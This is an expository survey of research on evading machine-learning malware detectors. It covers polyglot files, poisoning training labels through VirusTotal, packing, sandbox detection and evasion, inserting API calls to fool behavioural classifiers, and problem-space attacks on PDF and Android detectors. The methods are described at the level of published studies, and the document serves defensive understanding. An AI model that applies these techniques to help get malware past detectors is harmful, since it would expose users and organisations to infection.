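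Sometimes a file has no single correct type. Jana and Shmatikov built files that followed the rules of two archive formats at once, so the contents a user got depended on which program unpacked them. One got past 20 of their 36 scanners. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched security reports for real attacks that used files valid in several formats, which they call polyglots. They found 15 such attacks and obtained 30 of the files. IcedID, a widespread program for stealing banking details, used a file that was both a Windows help document and a script. When opened as a help document, the file displayed a harmless window and then started the script in the background.

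Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were valid both as images and as Java programs. The products probably identified the files as images and never examined the Java part.

Existing tools for recognising polyglots achieved an F1 score of at most 93.32%, while a neural network that Koch and colleagues trained for the task reached 99.20%. The F1 score combines the share of polyglots a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers generated the network's training and test files by imitating the real attacks, so its score may not hold for combinations of formats that attackers haven't yet used. A system that recognises a polyglot can send it to the scanner for each of its formats, so that at least one scanner uses the right parser.

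### Wrong labels in the training data

Two programs that read a file differently can also cause damage earlier, while someone is preparing the training data. Labelling hundreds of thousands of files by hand would take too long, so researchers commonly use labels from antivirus engines. The labels in the EMBER dataset, for example, came from VirusTotal.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker could exploit the practice of training detectors on antivirus labels. Antivirus engines often rely on short, specific byte sequences, whereas a learned detector usually combines measurements from much more of the file. Changing a few bytes of a file z can therefore produce a file z′ with the opposite antivirus label but almost the same feature vector (φ(z′) ≈ φ(z)). An attacker can submit many slight variants of z′ to a labelling service and wait for someone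 to collect them for training. A classifier trained on them learns the wrong label for that region of the feature space and later misclassifies the original z.

This attack only requires the engine and the learned detector to respond to different parts of the file. Both can parse the file correctly. The altered copies don't have to work, because nobody needs to run them.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea with 13 antivirus engines and eight learned detectors. They chose 30 malicious and 30 benign files as targets, and counted a file as benign only if all 13 engines labelled it benign. Detectors retrained with 100 altered copies for each target misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. Each target's copies made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies for all 60 targets made up 3.7%. Accuracy on other files hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.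 With the best of six defences, the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time.

These results assume that the victim collects the attacker's files, which is the least certain part of the attack. The team also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 engines. For 30 benign programs, the average number of engines reporting malware rose from 0 to 25.9, enough for most researchers to label them malicious. For 30 malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a benign label. An attacker could plausibly use VirusTotal to get harmless software labelled as malware, but the tests did not get malware labelled as harmless.

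### Parsing as the victim's software does

The obvious remedy for misreadings is to make the detector parse each file exactly as the victim's software will. Jana and Shmatikov explain why this is difficult for a detector that protects many people. Suppose users might open a file z with any of n programs, and Rᵢ(z) is the content that program i finds in it. The detector then has to examine

R₁(z) ∪ R₂(z) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(z)

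that is, everything that any of the programs would find. Different versions of a program count separately if they parse files differently, and a mail provider may not know which programs its users have. Even closely related programs can disagree. In one of Jana and Shmatikov's tests, the Linux program GNU tar unpacked a malformed archive with a warning, but File Roller, which uses GNU tar to do its unpacking, reported an error and produced nothing.

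Writing a parser that imitates another program's behaviour, including its mistakes, is also slow work. Jana and Shmatikov cite a count of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 of which involved file processing. A detector's programmers would have to do this work for every application they wanted to cover, and repeat part of it after each update.

Carmony and colleagues used Reader itself instead of imitating it, but their extractor was slow and needed upkeep. It took 3.93 seconds per file on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for libpdfjs, largely because they restored a clean copy of the virtual machine after every file. A company that receives 100,000 PDFs a day would need about 109 hours of processing, or five machines running all day, whereas libpdfjs would need less than an hour and a half on one machine. The team estimated that faster storage could save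 about two seconds per file. Adapting the extractor to each new version of Reader also took a few hours of manual work. The processing and manual work are manageable for a company that decides which version its employees use, but a public mail service would have to cover many versions and other PDF readers.

Even running the real program can miss malicious code. The extractor recorded only JavaScript that ran automatically when the document opened, so it missed nine malicious files that required some user action. It also has to run in a virtual machine with some of Reader's protections switched off, and an attack could in principle check for those conditions.

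The detector could instead obtain the parsed content from the application on the user's computer. Antivirus software already does something similar with archives, by scanning the extracted files when the user tries to open them. Jana and Shmatikov suggest extending this to other formats. The application would parse each file in a separate process with few privileges, and would pass the result to the detector before doing anything else with it. The detector would then not have to imitate the application's parser, and an attacker who compromised the parser would gain little. But the makers of applications and antivirus software would have to agree on a common interface, and the mail server could no longer stop the file before delivery.

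Defenders can also change the object so that it can be interpreted in fewer ways. For network traffic, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a "normalizer", a device that rewrites all incoming packets to remove ambiguities before they reach the monitor and the receiving computer. A trial version processed 100,000 packets per second, so they concluded that ordinary hardware could keep up with a connection of 100 megabits per second in both directions.

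Koch and colleagues applied a similar idea to images. Their tool removes everything that doesn't belong to the picture, and it cleaned every polyglot in the sample they checked by hand. Images suit this approach because their structure is fairly simple and they seldom need to contain anything else. Jana and Shmatikov doubt that rewriting would work for complicated formats, since the software has to parse a file correctly before it can rewrite it.

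### Block an unreadable file or let it through?

Any parser a detector uses will sometimes fail, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens to the file when it does. Ptacek and Newsham distinguish systems that "fail open", letting traffic continue without protection, from those that "fail closed", stopping it. A mail server can do either, but a passive network monitor always fails open because it only receives copies of the packets. An attacker who overloads or crashes the monitor can then proceed unobserved.

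Blocking unreadable files can help a great deal when the extractor reports its failures. Let s be the share of failures on malicious files that produce an error message. If the mail server blocks all of those files, the detection rate becomes

(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01]

If attackers always cause a failure and the extractor always reports it, q and s are both 1 and the server stops every malicious file. But in many of the misreadings described above, the parser reports no error and returns a plausible list of contents with the malicious part missing. An attacker who knows about the blocking rule will choose one of these misreadings, which makes s zero and returns the detection rate to 1%.

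The rule also affects ordinary users. If the extractor fails on 0.3% of benign files, a company receiving 100,000 benign documents a day would lose 300 of them. Blocking every file that departs from its format's specification would be much worse. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation have some structural irregularity.

Carmony and colleagues propose a narrower rule of blocking only the PDFs that Adobe Reader itself can't open. The user loses nothing, because the document would only have produced an error message. The rule is safe only if everyone uses the same version of Reader, since another version might open the file. When Reader can open a document but the detector's parser can't, the case for blocking is weaker, because the document may be legitimate and the fault is in the detector. The operator could hold such a file until the slower Reader-based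 extractor has examined it. At a failure rate of 0.3%, this would add about 20 minutes of processing a day for the company's 100,000 documents. It still wouldn't help with files that the first parser misread without reporting an error.

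## What if a program hides its code or acts differently when watched?

A program's author can keep its code unreadable until it runs, so a detector may extract little useful information from a file even if it parses the file exactly as Windows does. The usual method is packing, in which software called a packer compresses or encrypts the program and adds a short routine that restores the original code in memory when someone starts the file. The file on disk consists of this routine, some headers and a block of data that looks random. Features extracted from it therefore mostly describe the packing rather than the original program, and the assumption that the detector sees the whole program fails.

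Simple packers restore the whole program at once, so a defender can let the file run briefly and copy the original code from memory. The most elaborate packers restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. The complete program is therefore never in memory at one time, although automatic unpacking tools are usually designed on the assumption that it will be.

Packing also has legitimate uses, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing unlicensed copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security company had collected from customers worldwide. About 75% of the malware was packed, but up to half of the benign programs were also packed in some periods. A detector that blocked every packed file would therefore block a lot of ordinary software.

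### A theoretical limit on reading code

A defender might still try to work out what a program will do by analysing its instructions without running them. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) showed how hard an attacker can make this. Programs contain many fixed numbers, such as the address of the next instruction to run. Moser and colleagues replaced these numbers with calculations that always produce the same result, but someone reading the code can't see what that result is.

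Their strongest version relies on a well-known problem in logic called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false, grouped into clauses of three:

(v₁ or not v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or v₂ or v₄) and …

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes every clause of a formula true. It is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large formulas of this kind in a reasonable time. Suppose a program contains a formula that has no solution. Each time it runs, it picks random values for the variables and outputs 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't, so its output is always 0. A method that could determine exactly, for every program built this way, whether the output is always 0 could also solve 3SAT. Exact static analysis of such programs is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as 3SAT.

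This limit applies to exact analysis in the worst case. Heuristic methods can often solve a particular formula quickly, and a defender could run the calculation a few times and guess that the answer is always 0. To counter such guessing, Moser and colleagues mixed in formulas that do have solutions and had the program supply those solutions elsewhere in its code. To resolve these formulas, an analyst has to follow the program from the beginning, which is close to running it.

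The team tested its methods on three computer worms that four commercial scanners all recognised. After the changes, two of the scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. The two that did better were matching bytes in the worms' data, which the team had not changed. A more advanced research tool, which searched for the logical steps a program takes to copy itself, detected all three original worms but none of the altered versions. The simpler form of the disguise roughly tripled the size of the code and slowed demanding programs by about 50%, but this would do little to deter attackers because their malware runs on other people's computers.

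Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders also need to observe programs as they run. But their result doesn't rule out a learned static detector, because a classifier can use features that happen to differ between malicious and benign files without determining what a program does.

### Detecting malware or detecting packing?

Packing can be such a feature. If most of the malware in a training set is packed and most of the benign software isn't, a classifier can score well by recognising packers. Aghakhani and colleagues tested for this with 392,168 Windows programs. They began with 50,724 programs from real use, of which 4,396 were benign and unpacked, 12,647 were benign and packed, and 33,681 were malicious and packed. They ran these through nine existing packers and one of their own to produce another 341,444 files whose packer they knew. From each file they extracted more than 56,000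 static features, such as header fields, imported functions, text strings and short sequences of bytes.

They first trained a classifier on unpacked benign programs and packed malware, a mixture a researcher might easily collect by accident. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.8% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the benign programs. But it wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs.

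In a second experiment, the team used four of the packers for benign training files and the other five for malicious ones, then swapped the two groups in the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the packers, while guessing would have given 50%. The classifier had learned to recognise the packers, and the programs inside had almost no effect on its decisions.

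Training on benign and malicious files that use the same packers partly corrects this bias. When the team trained and tested on one packer at a time, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.5% to 9.9% of benign programs and missed 2.7% to 8.9% of malware. Packing therefore doesn't make static classification impossible, though many researchers had assumed it did.

The classifier could do this because packers leave some of the original file intact. UPX, a common packer, keeps one imported function from each library the original program used. Using only imported functions as features, the classifier correctly classified 89% of UPX-packed files. Most packers also preserve the headers of embedded resources, such as compressed archives in Microsoft's CAB format. About 39% of the benign programs in the original collection contained CAB headers, compared with 4% of the malware.

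But a CAB archive has little to do with whether a program steals passwords, and a malware author can easily add one. Aghakhani and colleagues took 2,494 malicious files that a carefully trained classifier had detected and inserted byte sequences and strings that are more common in benign software. The classifier then labelled 2,483 of the modified files benign.

### New packers and full encryption

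Even without such deliberate changes, some files will use packers that were missing from the detector's training data. The team trained the classifier without each of the nine packers in turn, then tested it on files that used the missing one. For six of the packers, the false-positive rate was between 5% and 17%. For the other three it rose to 44%, 47% and 83%. The packer with the highest rate removes version information that the others usually keep and that the classifier relied on. Malware authors often write their own packers, so another test may be more relevant. The team trained the classifier on the nine known packers and tested it on packed files from real use, where it missed about 42% of the malware.

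Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program with AES. When they trained and tested the classifier on files packed this way, it was still right 72.67% of the time. Encryption hides a program's contents but not its length, and the benign programs in this collection tended to be larger. Accuracy fell to 56.85% when the team removed file size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) from the features. It fell to exactly 50% when they also chose the remaining features from an equal number of benign and malicious files.

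No improvement to the classifier could have raised that last figure. If encryption removes every difference, a feature vector x is equally likely to come from a malicious or a benign program:

P(x | malicious) = P(x | benign)

Any threshold then flags the same share of malicious and benign files, so the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. An operator can block all such files, none of them, or a random selection.

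Commercial detectors appeared to come close to blocking all packed programs. In 2019 the team submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal and examined the results from six engines whose makers said they used machine learning on static features. These engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed benign programs. Harmless programs mislabelled this way can enter a training set as malware, and a classifier trained on that set then learns the same mistake.

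More recent work suggests that balancing the training data doesn't make a classifier learn what programs do. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained classifiers on six mixtures from the same collection. To find the features that mattered most, they used a tool that approximates a classifier with a simple decision tree. When all the benign programs were unpacked, the leading feature was a byte pattern that a common compiler produces. When both classes were packed, it was usually data from digital signatures, which benign programs were more likely to have. Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85–90% of the most important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. The exact percentage is less convincing than the general pattern, because they had to interpret what each feature means and a simple tree may misrepresent a complicated classifier.

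A defender could instead identify packed files first and examine them by other means. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that existing tools detect packed files less well when the packer is unfamiliar, though the learned model it proposes did considerably better. But a packed file may or may not be malicious, and the most direct way to find out is to run it.

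### From the sandbox to users' computers

A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, so a detector can ignore the wrapper and record the program's actions. These include creating files, starting other programs, and changing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Unlike the contents of a stored file, however, this record depends on the machine. The feature vector becomes

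x = φ(z, m)

where z is the program and m is the machine it runs on. Researchers usually train and test with a sandbox as m. A detector on an endpoint has to judge what happens on a user's machine, because people won't wait several minutes for a sandbox each time they open a program.

In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. An antivirus company supplied about a million records of some 26,000 programs that its customers in more than 100 countries had run between January and July 2018. About 900 of the programs were malware. The company's earlier checks had failed to classify any of the programs, so they are the kind that call for a behavioural detector. For comparison, the team collected records of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes over the same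 period.

They converted all the records to one format and trained three kinds of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018. They tested the networks on later programs, setting the threshold so that 1% of benign programs caused a false alarm. The table gives approximate results for the best of the three:

| Training records | Test records | True-positive rate | After the team's improvements |
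|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | – |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% | 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% | 52% |

The 17% figure is, if anything, too high, because it averages the 20 versions of the network that did best on the endpoint test itself. A developer with only sandbox data couldn't have known which versions those were. When the team chose versions by their performance in one of the training sandboxes, the same kind of network caught 11.2%.

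These rates apply only to programs that get past earlier checks, so they don't mean that antivirus software as a whole misses most malware. Suppose the earlier checks stop 95% of malware. A behavioural detector that catches 49% of the rest would raise the total to about 97.5%, and one that catches 95% would raise it to 99.75%. The first detector would leave about ten times as many infections as the second.

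### Why detection falls

Some of the drop comes from the different mix of programs on endpoints. A behavioural detector runs last, after other checks have removed the easy cases. About 24% of the malware in the endpoint test belonged to no known family, compared with 5% in the sandbox test. To measure the effect of the mix alone, Kaya and colleagues selected malware from the sandbox records in the same family proportions as on the endpoints. One network's true-positive rate fell from 93% to 63%.

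The benign programs were also harder to classify. Almost 8% of those in the endpoint test came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to its antivirus software, which make some of the same kinds of sensitive changes to a computer as malware. Earlier researchers often left out files on which antivirus engines disagreed. Doing the same here would have raised the rate for endpoint-trained networks from 49.5% to 66.9%, but only by removing more than a quarter of the programs the detector had to classify.

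The remaining fall, from 63% in the sandbox to 17% on endpoints, comes from differences between the sandbox and endpoint records. Many of these differences have innocent causes. For example, the launcher for Roblox, a game platform, downloads files or starts a game depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it downloaded files, while in the other it wrote a log and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. It didn't start a game in either sandbox, so a network trained on those records had no example of this ordinary behaviour.

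Sandboxes can also introduce misleading features. One sandbox's operator had apparently installed a Chinese web browser to make the machine resemble a typical Chinese computer. Malware that attaches itself to other programs attacked the browser, so the browser's name appeared in 9% of the programs' records, all from malicious programs. On endpoints, it appeared in only 0.2% of records, all from benign programs. The team found more than 100 features of this sort. They result accidentally from how a sandbox was set up and can appear even if the malware's author didn't know the sandbox existed.

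Some malware, however, checks for a sandbox and stops or behaves harmlessly if it finds one. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40–80% of malware uses at least one such technique. To study the effect, they took 30 malware families that appeared in both sandbox and endpoint data. They treated nine as probably evasive because they did less in the sandbox than on endpoints.

| Malware families | Caught in the sandbox | Caught on endpoints |
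|---|---|---|
| Probably evasive (9) | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Probably not evasive (21) | 83.0% | 23.3% |

The evasive families were easier to detect in the sandbox because they stopped early and left short records, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of malware. This failed on endpoints, where short records were no more likely than long ones to come from malware. Evasion had therefore made the sandbox results overstate how well the network would detect malware on endpoints.

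Attackers are responsible for part of the gap between 95% and 17%, but probably not most of it. Detection still fell from 83.0% to 23.3% for families with no sign of evasion. The difference between the two groups on endpoints is too small to tell us much, since the evasive group contained only 49 programs and one or two more detections would have removed it. Attackers don't cause the differences in users' behaviour, installed software and internet access, or determine the sandbox operators' choices. They are partly responsible for the harder mix of programs, because some malware reaches the last stage by being designed to pass the earlier ones, while other malware gets there because it is new or unusual. The study doesn't separate these two causes, and it deliberately left out attacks designed to fool the networks.

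### What improved detection on endpoints

To address these causes in sandbox-trained networks, the team first changed the mix of malware families in the training data to match the mix on endpoints, which raised the true-positive rate from 16.7% to 20.0%. They then rewarded the networks during training for representing two records of the same program from different sandboxes similarly. This was meant to discourage the networks from relying on the peculiarities of either sandbox, and it raised the rate to 21.6%.

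For endpoint-trained networks, they replaced some of the yes-or-no labels with degrees of suspicion. If d antivirus engines flagged a program, its label became

y = min((d/20)^0.75, 1)

so a program that ten engines flagged received a label of about 0.59 instead of 1. This and the similarity reward together raised the rate from 49.5% to 51.8%.

More data may help more than either technique. The true-positive rate was 35% with a quarter of the endpoint training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. An antivirus company with many more records could presumably do better than 52%, although Kaya and colleagues doubt that it would reach 95%. The records come from one company's customers in 2018, so the exact rates may not apply to current malware.

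Researchers still use sandbox records, which are much easier to obtain than records from users' machines. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) uses programs run in a sandbox to study what malware does after infection. *Trident* (2026) takes its behaviour reports from seven sandboxes, so it depends less on any single one, but its tests don't include users' machines.

### Can a sandbox pass for a real computer?

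If malware couldn't distinguish sandboxes from endpoints, it couldn't single them out, and laboratory results would also be more realistic. Defenders have been working on this for more than a decade. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes how each improvement led malware authors to look for something else. Early malware checked for traces of the software that runs virtual machines, so sandbox operators removed or disguised those traces. Malware then measured small differences in timing, so some operators moved to physical computers. After that, it checked for signs that a person had been using the machine, such as browsing history and personal files. In one earlier study, such signs distinguished real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy, and operators responded by adding artificial histories.

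Sui and colleagues looked for a newer difference between sandboxes and ordinary machines, the traces that AI software leaves. They compiled 450 possible traces from public software projects and checked for them on seven sandboxes and three ordinary machines with AI software installed. Twelve traces appeared on the ordinary machines and on none of the sandboxes. A sandbox operator could add imitations, but simple checks exposed the easier ones, and installing and maintaining the real software takes more resources.

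The team chose the three comparison machines because they had AI software. Many users' computers don't, so malware that runs only where it finds such software would also miss those users. An attacker who makes the check stricter loses victims, which gives the defender some protection even when the sandbox is imperfect.

### Adding harmless actions to the record

Malware can also carry out its malicious actions openly in the sandbox while adding others that mislead the classifier. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tarallo* against two neural networks that classify programs by their API calls, which are a program's requests to Windows. The method runs a malicious program several times in a sandbox and records its calls. It then calculates which extra calls would most lower the network's malware score, and where to insert them. Finally, it modifies the program to make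 those calls, without removing any existing ones, and runs it again.

When the team altered only the recorded sequence of calls, a feature-space attack, it fooled the first network more than 97% of the time, even when it limited the added calls to 20% of the original length. The attack needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

Altering the real program was less reliable, because a program doesn't make exactly the same calls each time it runs. Timing, network conditions and other software can change the sequence, so a call added at the right point in one run may come at the wrong point in the next. Digregorio and colleagues tried to solve this by basing the changes on the longest recorded run, and separately by looking for changes that worked on several runs at once.

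When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the altered programs escaped detection in 57–99% of runs, depending on the method and the limits on added calls. The 99% comes from the most restricted setting, which had only 73 runs, 72 of them successful. The loosest limits allowed far more programs to be included, and the two methods succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs and 65% of 1,571.

The team also tested the altered programs on a second network that it had not used to calculate the changes, and they evaded detection in 47–63% of runs. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the second network could not detect the original malware at its recommended threshold. To detect it, the team had to lower the threshold so far that the network also flagged 10–32.5% of benign programs, a rate no company would accept in practice.

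The modified malware kept its original function in 89% of cases, judging by whether it still made the calls common to all the original runs. Some of the other 11% may have failed this check only because of ordinary variation between runs.

All of these tests took place in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found much more variation on users' computers, so the added calls might end up in the wrong place more often there. The variation that makes endpoint detection difficult could also make this kind of attack less reliable, but nobody has tested Tarallo on users' computers.

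An attacker who controls a computer directly can imitate its user instead of adding calls to a program. *Whetstones* (2026) tested a detector that learns a machine's normal activity. On a public benchmark, the detection rate fell to 22–42% for the simulated attack that most resembled ordinary use. An attacker who matched normal activity perfectly would escape this detector, but would have to avoid most of the actions that make an attack worthwhile.

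## What can an attacker change if the features are extracted correctly?

An attacker can change the file itself even when feature extraction works perfectly. If someone adds 20 ordinary pages to a one-page invoice.pdf, the extractor correctly counts 21 pages, and the classifier may lower the score because most long documents are harmless. The malicious script in the file still runs. Of the five assumptions, only the assumption of no evasion has failed.

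How much an attacker can achieve this way depends on which changes leave the file working and how they affect the features. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with the first general mathematical account of the problem.

### Attacking the feature vector

The account starts with an attack on the feature values alone. A malicious file z has the feature vector x = φ(z), and the attacker looks for a list of changes δ (delta) that would make the classifier label x + δ benign. Some changes would produce impossible values, such as a negative number of pages, so a set of rules Ω (omega) defines which changes are allowed. For many kinds of software, the attacker can add features under Ω but not remove them.

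For a detector with one suspicion score g and a threshold τ, let f(x) = g(x) − τ. The feature-space attack is then the problem

minimise f(x + δ) over every δ that satisfies Ω

and it succeeds if the best solution, δ*, gives f(x + δ*) < 0. An attacker who wants a safety margin can require f to fall below some negative number instead.

For many classifiers, this problem is fairly easy to solve with calculus, because the gradient shows which features to change. But the solution is a list of feature values, which can't infect a computer, so the attacker still needs a file whose features match those values.

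With images, an attacker can carry the calculation back through the extractor φ to the pixels when φ is differentiable, meaning that calculus can give the effect of a tiny input change on the output. A PDF parser or a disassembler isn't differentiable, since a program can't contain slightly more of an instruction or request 3% of a permission. The attacker also can't run φ backwards to turn a vector into a file.

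The attacker therefore has to search among changes to real files. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A gradient-driven search identifies which feature changes would help, then looks for real changes that roughly produce them. A problem-driven search changes the file more or less at random, runs the detector on the result, and builds on the changes that lowered the score. The second method uses φ only in the forward direction, so it doesn't need an inverse.

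### Four limits on changes to real files

Let T be a sequence of changes to a file z, and T(z) the altered file. Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on T and call the set Γ (gamma).

The attacker can make only certain changes, called the *available changes*. Without the source code, for example, an attacker may be able to add code to a compiled program safely but not rewrite the existing code.

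The altered file must also do what the original did, a requirement called *preserved function*. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same, so researchers rely on tests, such as running both programs and comparing what they do. Ling and colleagues distinguish three things a Windows program can lose when altered: its valid format, its ability to run, and its malicious behaviour. A test that only checks whether the program starts would miss the loss of malicious behaviour.

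*Plausibility* means that the file should look normal to a person inspecting it, which is difficult to test automatically. Finally, the changes must *survive preprocessing*, the routine cleaning a defender might do before classification. If A is a cleaning step, such as deleting code that never runs, the requirement is A(T(z)) = T(z). Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on this ground. It added entries to an Android app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components), and a defender could detect and remove entries that the app never used.

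How much the last two constraints matter depends on the defender. A mail server that delivers or blocks attachments without human review does not check whether they look plausible, and many detectors do little cleaning. A researcher who enforces all four constraints may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do to a simple detector.

### Side-effect features

Keeping a file valid usually means changing more than the attacker intended. A piece of code may need a library, a permission or some extra settings, and each of these can alter a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η (eta), so that

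φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of the features in an Android app and flags the app if the total is above 0. A malicious app scores 2.5, and its author finds three components from benign apps that should lower its score.

| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious app | – | 2.5 |
| Add component A | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| Add component B | −0.9 | 0.4 |
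| Add component C | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Add the permission that A needs | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Add the permission that B needs | +0.5 | +0.3 |

In theory, the attack succeeds with a final score of −0.6. But the app won't work properly without the two permissions, and the working version scores +0.3, so the detector catches it.

Suppose the attacker finds another component, D, which has a weight of −0.5 and needs the same permission as A. The detector records only whether a permission is present, so D adds no new side effect and lowers the score to −0.2. If the original app had already requested both permissions, their weights would already have been included in the 2.5, and components A, B and C would have been enough. The same component can therefore have different side effects in different apps, so the attacker can't calculate them once and reuse the result for every app.

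Side effects can also help the attacker, since they need not consistently raise or lower the score. But they can never improve on δ*, the best solution in feature space, because the altered file's vector, x + δ* + η, must also satisfy Ω, and δ* already gives the lowest score that Ω allows. An attack that only just crosses the threshold in feature space can end up on either side of it once side effects are included, so attackers have good reason to aim well below it.

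### What a feature-space attack proves

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about the relation between attacks on vectors and attacks on files. The first is that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. Suppose some sequence T produces a working file that the detector calls benign. Subtract the original features from the new ones:

δ′ = φ(T(z)) − x

The rules in Ω come from what real changes can do, so δ′ must satisfy them. The detector called the file benign, so f(x + δ′) < 0. Therefore, δ′ is a successful feature-space attack.

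A defender can also use the theorem. If no allowed change to the vector evades the detector, no change to the file will either. This is easy to check for a linear detector with yes-or-no features that an attacker can only add. The lowest score the attacker can reach is the current score plus the negative weights of all features not yet present. If those weights added up to −2.1 in the example, the app would score at least 0.4 whatever its author added.

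This guarantee covers only the attacks that Ω allows. An earlier Android study let the attacker change at most 20 features, and a failed attack under that limit wouldn't rule out a successful one that changes 50. Even within the limit, a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, because the search may have missed one.

The second theorem gives a condition under which a feature-space attack is enough. Suppose that for every δ allowed by Ω, the attacker knows a valid sequence T with

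φ(T(z)) = x + δ

An attacker who can set each feature separately, with no side effects, can produce the file for δ* by changing the features one at a time until the whole vector matches. That file evades the detector. A matching file for δ* alone would be enough, but without this control the attacker might not know how to make it. Digital images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. If the condition holds for only some of the features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

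For most attacks on programs and documents, the two theorems don't settle whether the attack works. In the Android example, a feature-space attack exists, but nobody can add component A without its permission. Researchers have to try other combinations on real files to find out whether one works.

### Tests on a public PDF detector

PDFRate once ran as a public website that returned a suspicion score for any PDF. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) used it to test what an attacker could achieve with incomplete knowledge. Published descriptions covered 135 of PDFRate's 202 features. They could change 68 of these in real files, but 33 of those 68 could only be increased, while the other 35 could be changed freely.

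The attacks started with 100 malicious PDFs from PDFRate's own training data. PDFRate scored 97 of them at 100%. The first attack copied the feature values of a benign document into each malicious file. It tried 30 benign documents per file and submitted only the version that did best against a local imitation of PDFRate. The second attack followed the gradient of an imitation classifier, while also favouring regions where benign files were common.

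The altered files had median scores between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and what the attacker knew. In five of the six tests, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed a 50% threshold. Knowing the features mattered most. An attacker who knew only the features could reach a median of about 33%, compared with 28% for one who also had the training data and the learning algorithm.

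Access to the real training data made the attack more predictable. When the attack used the right algorithm but substitute training data, the local imitation of PDFRate gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFRate itself gave them 37%. With the real training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%.

Šrndić and Laskov also published the values they wanted for one file beside the values they got:

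| Feature | Original | Intended | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Object openings | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| Object endings | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| File size (bytes) | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The calculation gave a negative file size, which is impossible. It also gave an author's name with a length of zero but with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, so the real name had to have 11 characters. The attack still worked on most files despite errors like these, because enough of the other features had moved in the right direction.

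An attack that works on feature vectors can fail when the attacker has to build real files. PDFRate's designers tested their detector by editing feature vectors directly, giving the most important features random values typical of benign files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this test and also found that accuracy fell sharply. When they built real files to match the edited vectors, however, the attack had almost no effect, because they could alter only five of the ten features involved, and altering some of those changed others.

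The team changed features by adding content that PDFRate counted but PDF readers skip. This also violated the assumption that the detector and PDF readers interpret a file the same way, so these results don't quite isolate the effect of evasion. The experiment shows how features interfere with each other in real files, but a detector with a better parser would have ignored the added content.

### Evasion by trial and error

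Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, came closer to testing evasion alone. They first rebuilt each malicious PDF to remove irregularities that might confuse a parser. Their program then randomly deleted parts of the document, inserted material from three benign PDFs, or replaced parts with that material. It kept the versions with the lowest classifier scores and altered them again, for up to 20 rounds of 48 versions each. The program used only the score for each version and no information about how the classifier worked.

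Random changes often break a malicious document, so the team opened each altered file in a sandbox with an old version of Adobe Reader and counted it only if it contacted the same internet addresses as the original. This check is much stronger than confirming that the file opens, because the malicious code has to run before it can contact anything.

The two targets were Hidost, a detector that records which of 6,087 structural paths a PDF contains, and a copy of PDFRate. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion, and in their own test against what they called the strongest conceivable imitation of benign files, the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. For each detector, Xu and colleagues found evasive versions of all 500 of their malicious PDFs. They point out that previous studies had often assumed attackers could only add content. Their search could also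 delete content, and they used the sandbox to identify the versions that still worked.

The search against PDFRate took about a week on an ordinary desktop computer and produced 16,985 evasive versions. Inserting a page from a benign document was enough for 155 of the 500 files, while the hardest files needed sequences of up to 354 changes. In one case, adding a few pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43 because, as a side effect, the pages brought in fonts and other objects and shifted the positions and average lengths of existing ones.

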